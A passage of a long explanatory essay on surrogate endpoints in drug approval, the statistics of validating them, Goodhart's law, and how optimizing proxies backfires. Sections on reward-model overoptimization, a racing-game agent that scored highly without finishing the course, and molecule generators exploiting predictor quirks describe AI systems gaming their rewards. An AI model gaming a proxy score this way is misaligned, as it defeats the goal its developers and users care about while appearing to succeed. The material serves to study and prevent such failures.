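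Until the clinical result arrives, a developer is rewarded for moving the marker whether or not patients benefit. Sarepta's shares rose by more than 80% when FDA approved eteplirsen, RAPS reported. The company also received a voucher for a faster FDA review and later sold the voucher for $125 million. Makena's first owner priced the drug at $1,500 an injection, when pharmacies had been making the same drug for about $15.

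Delays in confirmatory trials also affect which drugs a company develops next. FDA approved all four of Sarepta's products on the basis of dystrophin before any of their confirmatory trials had produced results. If the eteplirsen trial had finished on time, its result could have helped Sarepta and FDA judge casimersen and Elevidys. Without it, they could compare candidates by how much protein each produced but had little way to learn whether the protein helped patients. The longer a confirmatory trial takes, the more rounds of drugs a company can select on the marker alone before anyone discovers a mistake.

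The best defense of paying companies early is Woodcock's argument that money from a weak first drug can fund a better second one. But this works only if the company can tell which drugs are better, which requires clinical results.

Investors eventually turned against Sarepta. Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reports that the company had lost most of its market value in two years and that Elevidys sales were falling. The deaths probably contributed more to these declines than the failure of EMBARK, since FDA had expanded the approval after that trial.

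A competitor, REGENXBIO, is now running its trials in a better order. REGENXBIO (2026) announced in June that it had finished treating the boys in the confirmatory study of its own Duchenne gene therapy, before applying for approval. The therapy also uses micro-dystrophin as its surrogate, but an approval can't slow recruitment for the study because recruitment is already complete.

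## What separates the markers that held from those that failed

A surrogate works when most of a drug's effect on patients comes through the marker, or at least rises and falls with the drug's effect on the marker. That was true of LDL cholesterol and viral load for many kinds of drug, but not of extra heartbeats or HDL cholesterol. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have looked for ways to tell in advance which markers will work. Their best test compares drugs' effects on the marker with their effects on patients across many trials, and it is reliable only for the kinds of drug those trials covered.

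### Why a correlation in patients is not enough

Heart attack survivors with few extra heartbeats, people with high HDL cholesterol and dialysis patients with high hemoglobin all tended to live longer. Yet drugs that improved these markers mostly failed to prolong life, and some shortened it. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives several reasons why a marker that predicts patients' outcomes may not predict a drug's effect on those outcomes.

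The marker and the outcome may share a cause. Pregnant women with HIV who have high CD4 counts are less likely to infect their babies, because the amount of virus in the blood affects both the CD4 count and the risk of transmission. Interleukin-2 given late in pregnancy would raise a woman's CD4 count without reducing the virus, so it wouldn't protect her baby.

A marker may also reflect only one of a disease's several causes. In a Swedish trial, one whooping cough vaccine prevented 85% of cases and another prevented 58%. The less effective vaccine produced more of both antibodies that researchers considered the leading markers. The more effective vaccine probably worked by triggering immune responses to other parts of the bacterium.

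This problem can also make an effective treatment look ineffective. In a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint.

Even a marker on the right causal path may mislead if nobody knows how large, early or lasting a change must be to help patients. An hour after treatment for a heart attack, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase had restored normal blood flow in 51% of patients, compared with 37% on the older drug alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day death rates were almost the same (7.43% on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase). Reteplase had been behind at half an hour (27% compared with 39%), and blood flow at that point may have mattered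 more.

Finally, a drug can cause harm that the marker doesn't reflect. This was the main problem with flecainide and torcetrapib, and probably with high doses of epoetin.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment has no effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment has no effect on the clinical endpoint. By this definition, a drug that doesn't affect the surrogate must not affect the clinical endpoint either, and vice versa.

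Nobody can check that definition directly without many trials, so Prentice added a criterion that researchers can check in a single trial. Let *T* be the true clinical endpoint, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment a patient received. The criterion is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where f(T | S) means the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value. In words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Flecainide clearly broke this rule. If patients with equally few extra beats had died at the same rate with and without the drug, suppressing the beats could not have raised the death rate.

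The criterion applies to a particular set of treatments. For example, Prentice wrote that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure pills, but is unlikely to be one when they compare cholesterol drugs.

Few surrogates meet the criterion, because almost any side effect that matters to patients violates it. Tumor shrinkage could qualify as a surrogate for survival only if a cancer drug and the comparison treatment caused deaths from toxicity equally often. Survival among patients whose tumors didn't shrink would also have to be the same on both treatments.

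Timing is another obstacle. Prentice pointed to a large US trial in which lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take years to appear and may never fully make up for past damage. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in this strict sense.

Even when a surrogate meets the criterion, that is hard to prove. Researchers must show that no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the share of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. But Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) note in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* that researchers can estimate this share precisely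 only when the treatment has a massive effect on the clinical endpoint, which is rare.

The share can also exceed 100%, so it isn't a true proportion. In two ovarian cancer trials, delayed progression "explained" 134% of the effect on survival, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%. When vision at six months was the surrogate for vision at one year, the estimate was 61%, with an interval from −19% to 141%.

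### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the best-known case of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a drug harms patients even though it improves a marker associated with better outcomes. The 2007 paper *Criteria for surrogate end points* named the paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion or stricter criteria.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 untreated patients die within a year. A drug improves a marker, which prevents 15 of those deaths, but it also causes 30 deaths by another route, such as a disturbance of the heart rhythm. On the drug, 50 − 15 + 30 = 65 of every 1,000 patients die. Someone who looked only at the marker would have expected 35. The drug raises the death rate by 30%, even though improving the marker does save lives.

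*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether this could happen:

- Could the drug harm patients by a route that doesn't involve the marker?
- Could the link between the marker and the outcome come from a shared cause?
- Could the drug change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

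If the answer to all three questions is no, the paradox can't occur. In practice the answer is usually "probably not", which is a judgment about biology. For HDL and torcetrapib, the answers to the first two questions turned out to be yes, or very likely yes.

The third question is easy to overlook. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example in which the drug affects survival only through the marker. For 700 of the 1,000 patients, the marker hardly matters, because at least 98% survive whether its value is good or bad. The other 300 die if their marker value is bad. The drug greatly improves the marker in the 700 but worsens it in some of the 300, so the number of patients with a good marker value rises from 308 to 930 while deaths rise from 26 to 75.

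Real drugs probably seldom behave like that. It is an unlikely explanation for CAST, since every patient compared had responded to the drug.

Yin and colleagues also used outcomes from an earlier group of untreated patients to calculate how strong the marker's own effect must be to rule out the paradox. In the invented example, giving everyone a good marker value instead of a bad one would save 301 lives per 1,000. By their formula, it would have to save about 372 to show from the marker alone that the drug wasn't harmful. The formula assumes that the drug affects the outcome only through the marker, so it can't rule out harm from a drug like flecainide, even if the marker meets the threshold.

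*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) credits Wu and others with another pair of conditions, which trial data can test. The first is that better marker values go with better average outcomes. The second is that treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated patients with the same marker value. If both hold, a drug that shifts the marker toward better values can't harm patients on average.

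The Normal Hematocrit trial shows why both conditions are necessary. Hematocrit met the first, because patients with higher hematocrits did better in both groups. But if the excess deaths in the higher-target group were real, patients in that group must have died more often, at some hematocrit values, than patients with the same hematocrit in the other group.

A drug can help patients on average and still harm some of them, even when the surrogate meets Prentice's criterion. Ma and colleagues constructed such a case, in which the drug never worsens anyone's surrogate and improving the surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The drug raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of patients do worse on it than they would have without it.

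Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can run all these checks only in a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. When a new drug is tested on the surrogate alone, they have to assume that the relationship seen in earlier trials still holds.

### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can test that assumption, to some extent, by looking at many trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out the standard method. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the clinical endpoint, βᵢ. They then treat each trial as one point on a graph and fit a line:

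βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

*Trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in effects on the clinical endpoint that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means effects on the surrogate perfectly predict effects on the clinical endpoint, and 0 means they don't predict them at all.

A marker can predict outcomes in individual patients without predicting which treatments improve those outcomes, and the reverse is also possible. In myeloma, residual disease predicts how long individual patients live, but in FDA's analysis it did not predict which treatments prolong life. Amyloid plaque showed roughly the opposite pattern.

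Buyse and colleagues tried the method on 1,194 women in four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. Four trials were too few to fit a useful line, so they split the two larger ones by hospital, which gave 50 data points. The trial-level R-squared between treatment effects on progression and on survival was about 0.94. They concluded that progression could replace survival as the endpoint in such trials but would save little time, since most patients died within a year of progressing. A marker that comes shortly before the outcome is often more reliable because less can intervene between them, but it also shortens the trial less.

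In a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, researchers judged vision at six months too unreliable a surrogate for vision at one year, although the two are the same measurement made half a year apart. R-squared across the trial's 36 centers was only 0.69.

Both figures are less reliable than they look. All the ovarian trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the result is weak evidence about other drugs. When a center has few patients, chance differences between the treatment groups also shift the estimated effects on progression and survival together. A healthier treatment group will have later progression and longer survival even if the treatment does nothing, and this can inflate R-squared. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a report from a professional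 society for health economics, recommends methods that correct for this problem.

It is also hard to say how high R-squared must be. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets us predict some benefit on the clinical endpoint. Suppose that past trials predict 4% fewer strokes for each point that a drug lowers blood pressure, and that the prediction for a new trial could be wrong by 12 percentage points either way. A drug would have to lower blood pressure by more than 3 points before we could be confident that it prevents any strokes.

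The margin has to be a prediction interval, which covers the likely result of a new trial, rather than a confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty in the average. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) argues for prediction intervals because people use surrogates to predict the results of new trials, and a narrow confidence interval can hide large differences between trials.

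Woodcock and Unger were in effect arguing about the surrogate threshold effect for dystrophin, the smallest increase in the protein that would predict a clinical benefit. Nobody could calculate that threshold without earlier drugs that had raised dystrophin.

### Why the fitted line may fail for a new kind of drug

Blood pressure is probably the most thoroughly tested surrogate. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis, presented to FDA's advisers in 2005, of randomized trials with about 500,000 patients. It examined five classes of drug separately because each could have its own side effects. The drugs' effects on blood pressure predicted their effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less reliably, and on heart failure poorly.

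We can see why the class of drug matters by splitting a drug's effect into two parts:

effect on patients = λ × (effect on the marker) + u

Here λ is the benefit from each unit of change in the marker, and *u* is everything the drug does by other routes. Drugs in one class often have a similar *u*, which the fitted line absorbs, so the points can lie very close to the line even if *u* is large. A drug with a new mechanism has a new *u*, and the old trials contain no information about it.

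Torcetrapib is the clearest example of how a surrogate can fail when it is applied to a new class of drug. It lowered LDL cholesterol, and a line fitted to the statin trials would have predicted fewer cardiovascular events as a result, but the drug's other effects outweighed that benefit. Fleming and Powers use it to warn against "bridging", which means using evidence from one class of drug to justify a surrogate for another.

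Testing several drug classes reduces this risk but does not remove it. If drugs with five different mechanisms all fall near the same line, then *u* has usually been small, and it is reasonable to expect it to be small for a sixth. Drugs with different mechanisms do fall near the same line for LDL, viral load and blood pressure. The evidence for amyloid plaque comes only from antibodies, so it does not support the same expectation for a drug with another mechanism.

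Hsiao and colleagues offer a way to measure the risk when there is only one earlier trial. They simulate many relationships between surrogate and outcome that differ somewhat from the one in that trial, and calculate how often the new drug would be harmful. If a small change in the relationship would turn benefit into harm, the surrogate gives little protection. The method is useful, but someone still has to decide how large a change is plausible, which depends on what the new drug does in the body.

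It helps if a surrogate lies on the causal path to the disease, as people often say it must, but several markers that did so were still disappointing. Lack of dystrophin causes Duchenne, genetic evidence strongly implicates amyloid in Alzheimer's, and high blood sugar damages small blood vessels. These markers fell short because the change in the marker was too small, came too late, or had little to do with the outcome that mattered most. The markers that held were causes that drugs could still usefully change after the disease had begun, without doing much other harm.

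### How many surrogates pass the test

Most surrogates for chronic diseases have no published test of this kind. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease* (2024), a review led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University, found no meta-analysis for 22 of 37 markers and consistently strong links to clinical outcomes for only 3. The Institute for Progress' figures come from this review.

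For the other 15 markers, the reviewers found 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 pairings of a marker with a clinical outcome. They called an association strong if the correlation was at least 0.85 or R-squared was at least 0.72. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation or R-squared, only 10 had at least one strong result. For the other 50 pairings, the meta-analyses gave only slopes or similar estimates, and about half of those pairings had at least one statistically significant result. A significant slope shows that the marker predicts the outcome to some degree, but not that it predicts it well.

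Delayed progression in colorectal cancer and myeloma would fail the same cutoff, and so would plaque removal in Alzheimer's, by Biogen's figures.

*Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports that Wallach asked FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for each marker in its table, or to state that no studies exist. That seems a modest request. Companies often don't do the analysis either. The ISPOR task force found that few submissions to the agencies that advise health systems on paying for drugs included rigorous validation, although suitable methods exist.

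Many rare diseases have too few trials to fit a line, and a good marker can fall below 0.72 because the trials were small. In their 2012 ranking of endpoints, Fleming and Powers placed viral load only in the "reasonably likely" category, and only for some HIV treatments, yet it has held up very well. We can't estimate how often surrogates fail from the well-known failures, because researchers usually ran a large trial only where there was enough money or doubt to justify one.

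### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Statistical methods for evaluating surrogates can show whether a marker predicts well, but not how selecting drugs by their effect on the marker might make that prediction fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relationship to the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise and affects every imperfect measure. If a score equals the true value plus random error, the top scorers will tend to have errors in their favor as well as high true values. If half of the variation in scores is noise, a drug that scores 10 points above the mean has an expected true value about 5 points above it.

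*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. The link may be weaker or reversed there.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that changes the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' records can raise their grades without teaching them anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, which may exploit the measure deliberately or respond to a reward for improving it.

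The table gives the variant that seems to fit each case best.

| Main variant | Marker and drug | Mechanism | Harm or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Extra heartbeats, flecainide and encainide | Slowing the heart's electrical signal suppressed extra beats but could start fatal rhythms | Death rate more than doubled |
| Causal | HDL cholesterol, torcetrapib | Raising HDL did little, and the drug raised blood pressure and aldosterone | Death rate 58% higher |
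| Causal | CD4 count, interleukin-2 | The drug multiplied cells without reducing the virus | No significant benefit |
| Causal | HbA1c, rosiglitazone | The drug caused fluid retention and raised LDL | More heart failure, possibly more heart attacks |
| Causal | Cancer progression, PI3K inhibitors | The drugs also damaged healthy immune functions | Serious infections, possibly more deaths |
| Extremal | HbA1c, intensive treatment in ACCORD | Doctors pushed blood sugar close to normal, quickly and with many drugs | Death rate 22% higher |
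| Extremal | Hemoglobin, epoetin and darbepoetin | Near-normal levels required much higher doses | Strokes nearly doubled in TREAT |
| Regressional | Breast cancer progression, bevacizumab | FDA approved the drug on one unusually large effect | Severe side effects, no detectable survival gain |
| Regressional | Preterm birth, Makena | The placebo group in the first trial probably had an unusually high rate by chance | Twelve years on sale without confirmed benefit |
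| Regressional | Amyloid plaque, aducanumab | FDA turned to plaque after the clinical results had conflicted | Frequent brain swelling, uncertain benefit |
| Adversarial | Dystrophin, Sarepta's drugs | Approval rewarded raising the protein before anyone knew how much would help | No confirmatory trial has met its main goal |

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and most of these cases could go in more than one row. If the high doses of epoetin, rather than the hemoglobin level itself, did the harm, those trials belong in the causal row. Sarepta's first drug raised dystrophin to levels far below those in people with Becker muscular dystrophy, so those levels were also outside the range of the evidence. "Adversarial" doesn't imply dishonesty, since a company that sincerely believes in a marker responds to the same reward.

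The "causal" label is too broad to be very informative, because every drug is an intervention. It fits interleukin-2 best, since the drug raised the CD4 count without affecting the cause of the disease. In Manheim and Garrabrant's description, changing a measure directly leaves the goal unchanged. Flecainide changed the measure but also killed patients, and a theory of how measures stop tracking goals doesn't by itself explain why a drug is poisonous.

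One definition of a Goodhart effect is a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, that relationship held within both groups, and only comparing the groups revealed the problem. Makena fits this definition worst, because the larger trial found no effect even on the proxy, early births.

Noise alone can't explain the deadliest cases. In the simple regressional model, drugs with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than their scores indicate. The top-scoring drug would therefore tend to help less than expected, but it would not usually be worse than no treatment. For a drug to be worse than that, it has to cause harm that the score doesn't measure, or push the marker into a range where more is no longer better.

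## What happens when a stand-in measure is optimized harder

When a company scores many candidate drugs on a proxy and develops the one with the highest score, that drug will usually be less good than its score suggests. Whether scoring more candidates still leads to a better drug depends mostly on how extreme the errors in the score can be and whether the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors.

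### Picking the best of N candidates

In the simplest model, a candidate's score *M* is its true benefit *G* plus an error *ξ*:

M = G + ξ

Suppose the benefit and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. The average candidate has a benefit of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation, roughly how far a typical candidate is from the average. Someone scores *N* candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

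According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), when errors are normal, the share of the winner's score that is real benefit is, on average, the variance of the benefit divided by the sum of the variances of the benefit and the error. If the benefit and the error have equal spread, half of the score is real benefit and half is luck. If the error has twice the spread of the benefit, only a fifth is real.

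The table shows the winner's average true benefit for two kinds of error with the same spread. The last column shows the average if the winner had been picked using a perfect measure.

| Candidates | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error | Perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

When errors are normally distributed, a larger search always increases the expected benefit, but by less and less. The benefit grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*, so going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 1.1 units. The overstatement grows just as fast. The best of a million candidates scores 6.9 on average but delivers a benefit of 3.4. That would disappoint its developers, though it is still much more than the best of ten delivers.

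An error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, a laboratory test might usually be accurate but occasionally give a wildly wrong result. The table uses a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The heavy tail makes almost no difference with ten candidates, but with a million, the winner is barely better than a candidate picked at random.

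Under a normal distribution, an error of at least five standard deviations is about a hundred times rarer than one of at least four, so a very high score most likely combines a fairly large benefit with a fairly large error. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer, so a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary candidate. The highest score among a million candidates is then typically nearly 70, almost all of it error.

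### When harder selection stops helping

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several distributions, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the benefit. With normal errors, the correlation between score and benefit among the top scorers falls extremely slowly to zero as selection gets stricter. When the benefit has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (a very heavy tail), the average benefit of the selected candidates rises, then falls back to that of unselected candidates.

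Among the top scorers in that second case, a higher score goes with a lower benefit. Every candidate above a very high threshold needed a huge error to get there, and a poor candidate needed a slightly larger error than a good candidate did. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further its actual error tends to overshoot, so the poorest candidates tend to get the highest scores.

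El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. If score and benefit have a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no stricter than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends heavily on the distributions. Selection never backfires if the errors are normally distributed. In one of their examples, benefit and error both followed power laws, with a thinner tail for the benefit, and selection began to backfire only at about the top one in 4 million.

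*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a more general result. If the error is independent of the benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection yields no more benefit on average than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the benefit has no upper limit, the average benefit grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal proofs. The word "catastrophic" is misleading, because choosing the top scorers is never worse on average than choosing at random as long as the error is independent of the benefit.

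The weakest assumption here is that the error is independent of the benefit, since a predictor's largest errors may well occur on the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of benefit, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. Selecting harder then makes the average benefit of the selected candidates fall without limit.

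Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence more closely. If benefit and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average benefit of candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

This stays positive whenever the benefit varies more than the error. It can turn negative if the error varies more and is largest for bad candidates, but then the score would already be negatively correlated with benefit among unselected candidates, and a preliminary check should reveal that. So if benefit and error are jointly normal, a proxy can't work at first and become harmful later.

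In the second example, the benefit is never below zero, and candidates with less benefit tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. Selecting harder drives the benefit toward zero, the worst possible value. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. How the errors relate to the benefit can therefore matter as much as how large they get.

### Harm from what the proxy leaves out

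Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that optimizing a proxy can lead to a worse outcome even without measurement error. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. An optimizer will give up any amount of an omitted attribute for a small gain in an included one. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

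The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. As the proxy is optimized, total value rises at first, then falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy covers any other pair of attributes. A second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. This condition, called compactness, is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the outcome becoming either impossible or worse than any chosen level.

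The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees a loss only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of two attributes and the proxy counts just one. Fully optimizing the proxy gives a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss from a start of 3 of each attribute (a total of 6) but a gain from a start of 2 of each (a total of 4). The condition is too strong because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too.

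Neth proposes a simpler condition under which optimizing a proxy to the end must do harm. The proxy omits some attribute that is above its minimum today, and pushing that attribute to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other attributes. Drugs often seem to meet this condition. For example, a patient's liver works today, and no cholesterol level would make up for destroying it.

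But drug design may not involve the trade-offs the model assumes. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model rules out improvements without trade-offs. Chemists do sometimes find a molecule that is both more effective and safer than the last one. The theorems also describe only the end result of optimization, and no drug company optimizes anything that far. They show that a harmful result is possible, but not how much optimization it would take to reach it.

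Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about very capable AI systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. Limiting the system's abilities by the right amount gives good results.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models often use a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people think of the answers.

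Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when developers optimize such a proxy too hard. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results to serve as proxies. They optimized answers against each proxy, either by generating up to 60,000 answers and picking the one with the highest proxy score or by training the language model further.

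The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For picking the best answer, the true gain *R* closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data did better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

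Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the true score, because they would make it rise forever. Heavy tails could explain it, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two later reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. The errors more likely depend on the answer, with the proxy overrating answers unlike those it learned from.

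Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could then earn an enormous average reward by very rarely giving an answer that the reward hugely overestimates, which hardly changes its overall behavior.

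*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much the amount of data matters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and each search covered up to 8,192 answers.

The highest true score that any search reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the judgments were free of noise, and it still fit well when noise reversed a third of them. If the gain is exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. According to the researchers' theory, once a search has used all the information the comparisons contain about the true score, searching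 harder can't help and may do harm.

Both experiments used a model as the "truth", so they show how one model diverges from another rather than how either diverges from people. The problem also occurs outside such experiments. Kwa and colleagues mention a program trained to play a racing video game that got a high score without completing the course.

### Programs that design molecules

Chemists now use similar methods to design drugs. A program called a generator proposes molecules, a scoring function rates them, and the generator learns to propose ones that score higher. The scoring function is often a model trained on laboratory results to predict which molecules act on a certain protein.

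Renz and colleagues warned in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019) that generators could fail in ways that the usual performance measures do not detect. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes and repeats the main test from that paper. Renz and colleagues took three sets of 667 to 842 molecules with known laboratory results and split each set in half. They trained one predictor on the first half and had three generators maximize its score. They also trained two control predictors whose scores the generators did not use, one on the same half with a different random starting point and one on the other half.

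The target score rose while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. If the generators were finding molecules that really worked, all three predictors should have given them high scores, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the one predictor used to guide them.

Langevin and colleagues, two of whom worked at the drug company Sanofi, disputed this. They set aside some ordinary molecules that no predictor had been trained on and found the same disagreement. For the highest-scoring of these molecules, the target score differed by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the score of a control predictor trained on the other half of the data. For one protein, EGFR, even the molecules with target scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had control scores below 0.2. The predictors had been trained on as few as 40 active molecules, so they were poor before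 any optimization.

When Langevin and colleagues used predictors that agreed on ordinary molecules and started the generators from similar molecules, the gap nearly disappeared. They were probably right that the generators had only selected for a poor predictor's errors, but a chemist who trusted the target score would have been misled either way.

Some molecules that satisfied all three predictors still had long chains with sulfur–sulfur bonds and other features no chemist would want in a drug. Predictors trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so agreement from a second predictor is weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

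Physics-based scores can be exploited too. Docking programs estimate how tightly a molecule fits into a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports that when a run optimized the docking score alone, the best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy. Such molecules tend to dissolve poorly and stick to many proteins. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes generators adding long, floppy chains that touch more of the protein, which inflates the docking score but makes the molecule harder to synthesize and less able to enter cells. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* notes that such flaws do limited damage when chemists use a score only to rank finished molecules. The risk is greater when the generator optimizes the score directly.

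One remedy is to keep the search close to molecules on which the predictors are reliable. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a system called DyRAMO that rewards a molecule only if it is similar enough to every predictor's training data. If the similarity requirements are too strict, no molecule can satisfy them all, and if they are too loose, the predictions become unreliable. DyRAMO therefore runs the design process repeatedly and adjusts the requirements to find a good compromise.

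Yoshizawa and colleagues tested DyRAMO by designing cancer drugs that block EGFR, survive in the body and pass through cell membranes. It set minimum similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for passing through membranes. Without these limits, the generator produced molecules that had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With them, many of the molecules contained the core structure of known EGFR drugs, and some were predicted to block the protein at very low concentrations.

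The most convincing result is that DyRAMO designed an approved drug after the researchers had removed the approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' data. The properties of the other molecules it designed have only been predicted. Staying close to known molecules makes it harder to discover new kinds of drugs, and discovering them is one of the main reasons to use a generator.

*Confidence is the key* (2026) describes a way to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that can pass through membranes. It uses conformal prediction, a method that checks a predictor's confidence against known examples. Of the scoring rules tested, one that gave partial credit ranked last in the number of distinct, chemically valid molecules it produced, but first in the number that the predictor confidently rated as permeable.

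### What carries over to drugs in patients

A generator can raise a predictor's computed score with a molecule that does nothing, but a blood marker has to change in a patient. If a molecule only appears to lower LDL cholesterol, a trial with a few hundred patients will show that it doesn't, after the company has wasted money but before many people have taken the drug. Such trials also measure the average change in a marker fairly precisely, so random error matters much less than it does for a predictor's score.

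The remaining error is the difference between what the drug does to the marker and what it does for the patient. Interleukin-2 did raise CD4 counts and torcetrapib did raise HDL, so measuring those markers more accurately would not have revealed this error. Nobody knows whether such errors are heavy-tailed across drugs, because too few drugs have gone through large trials with clinical endpoints.

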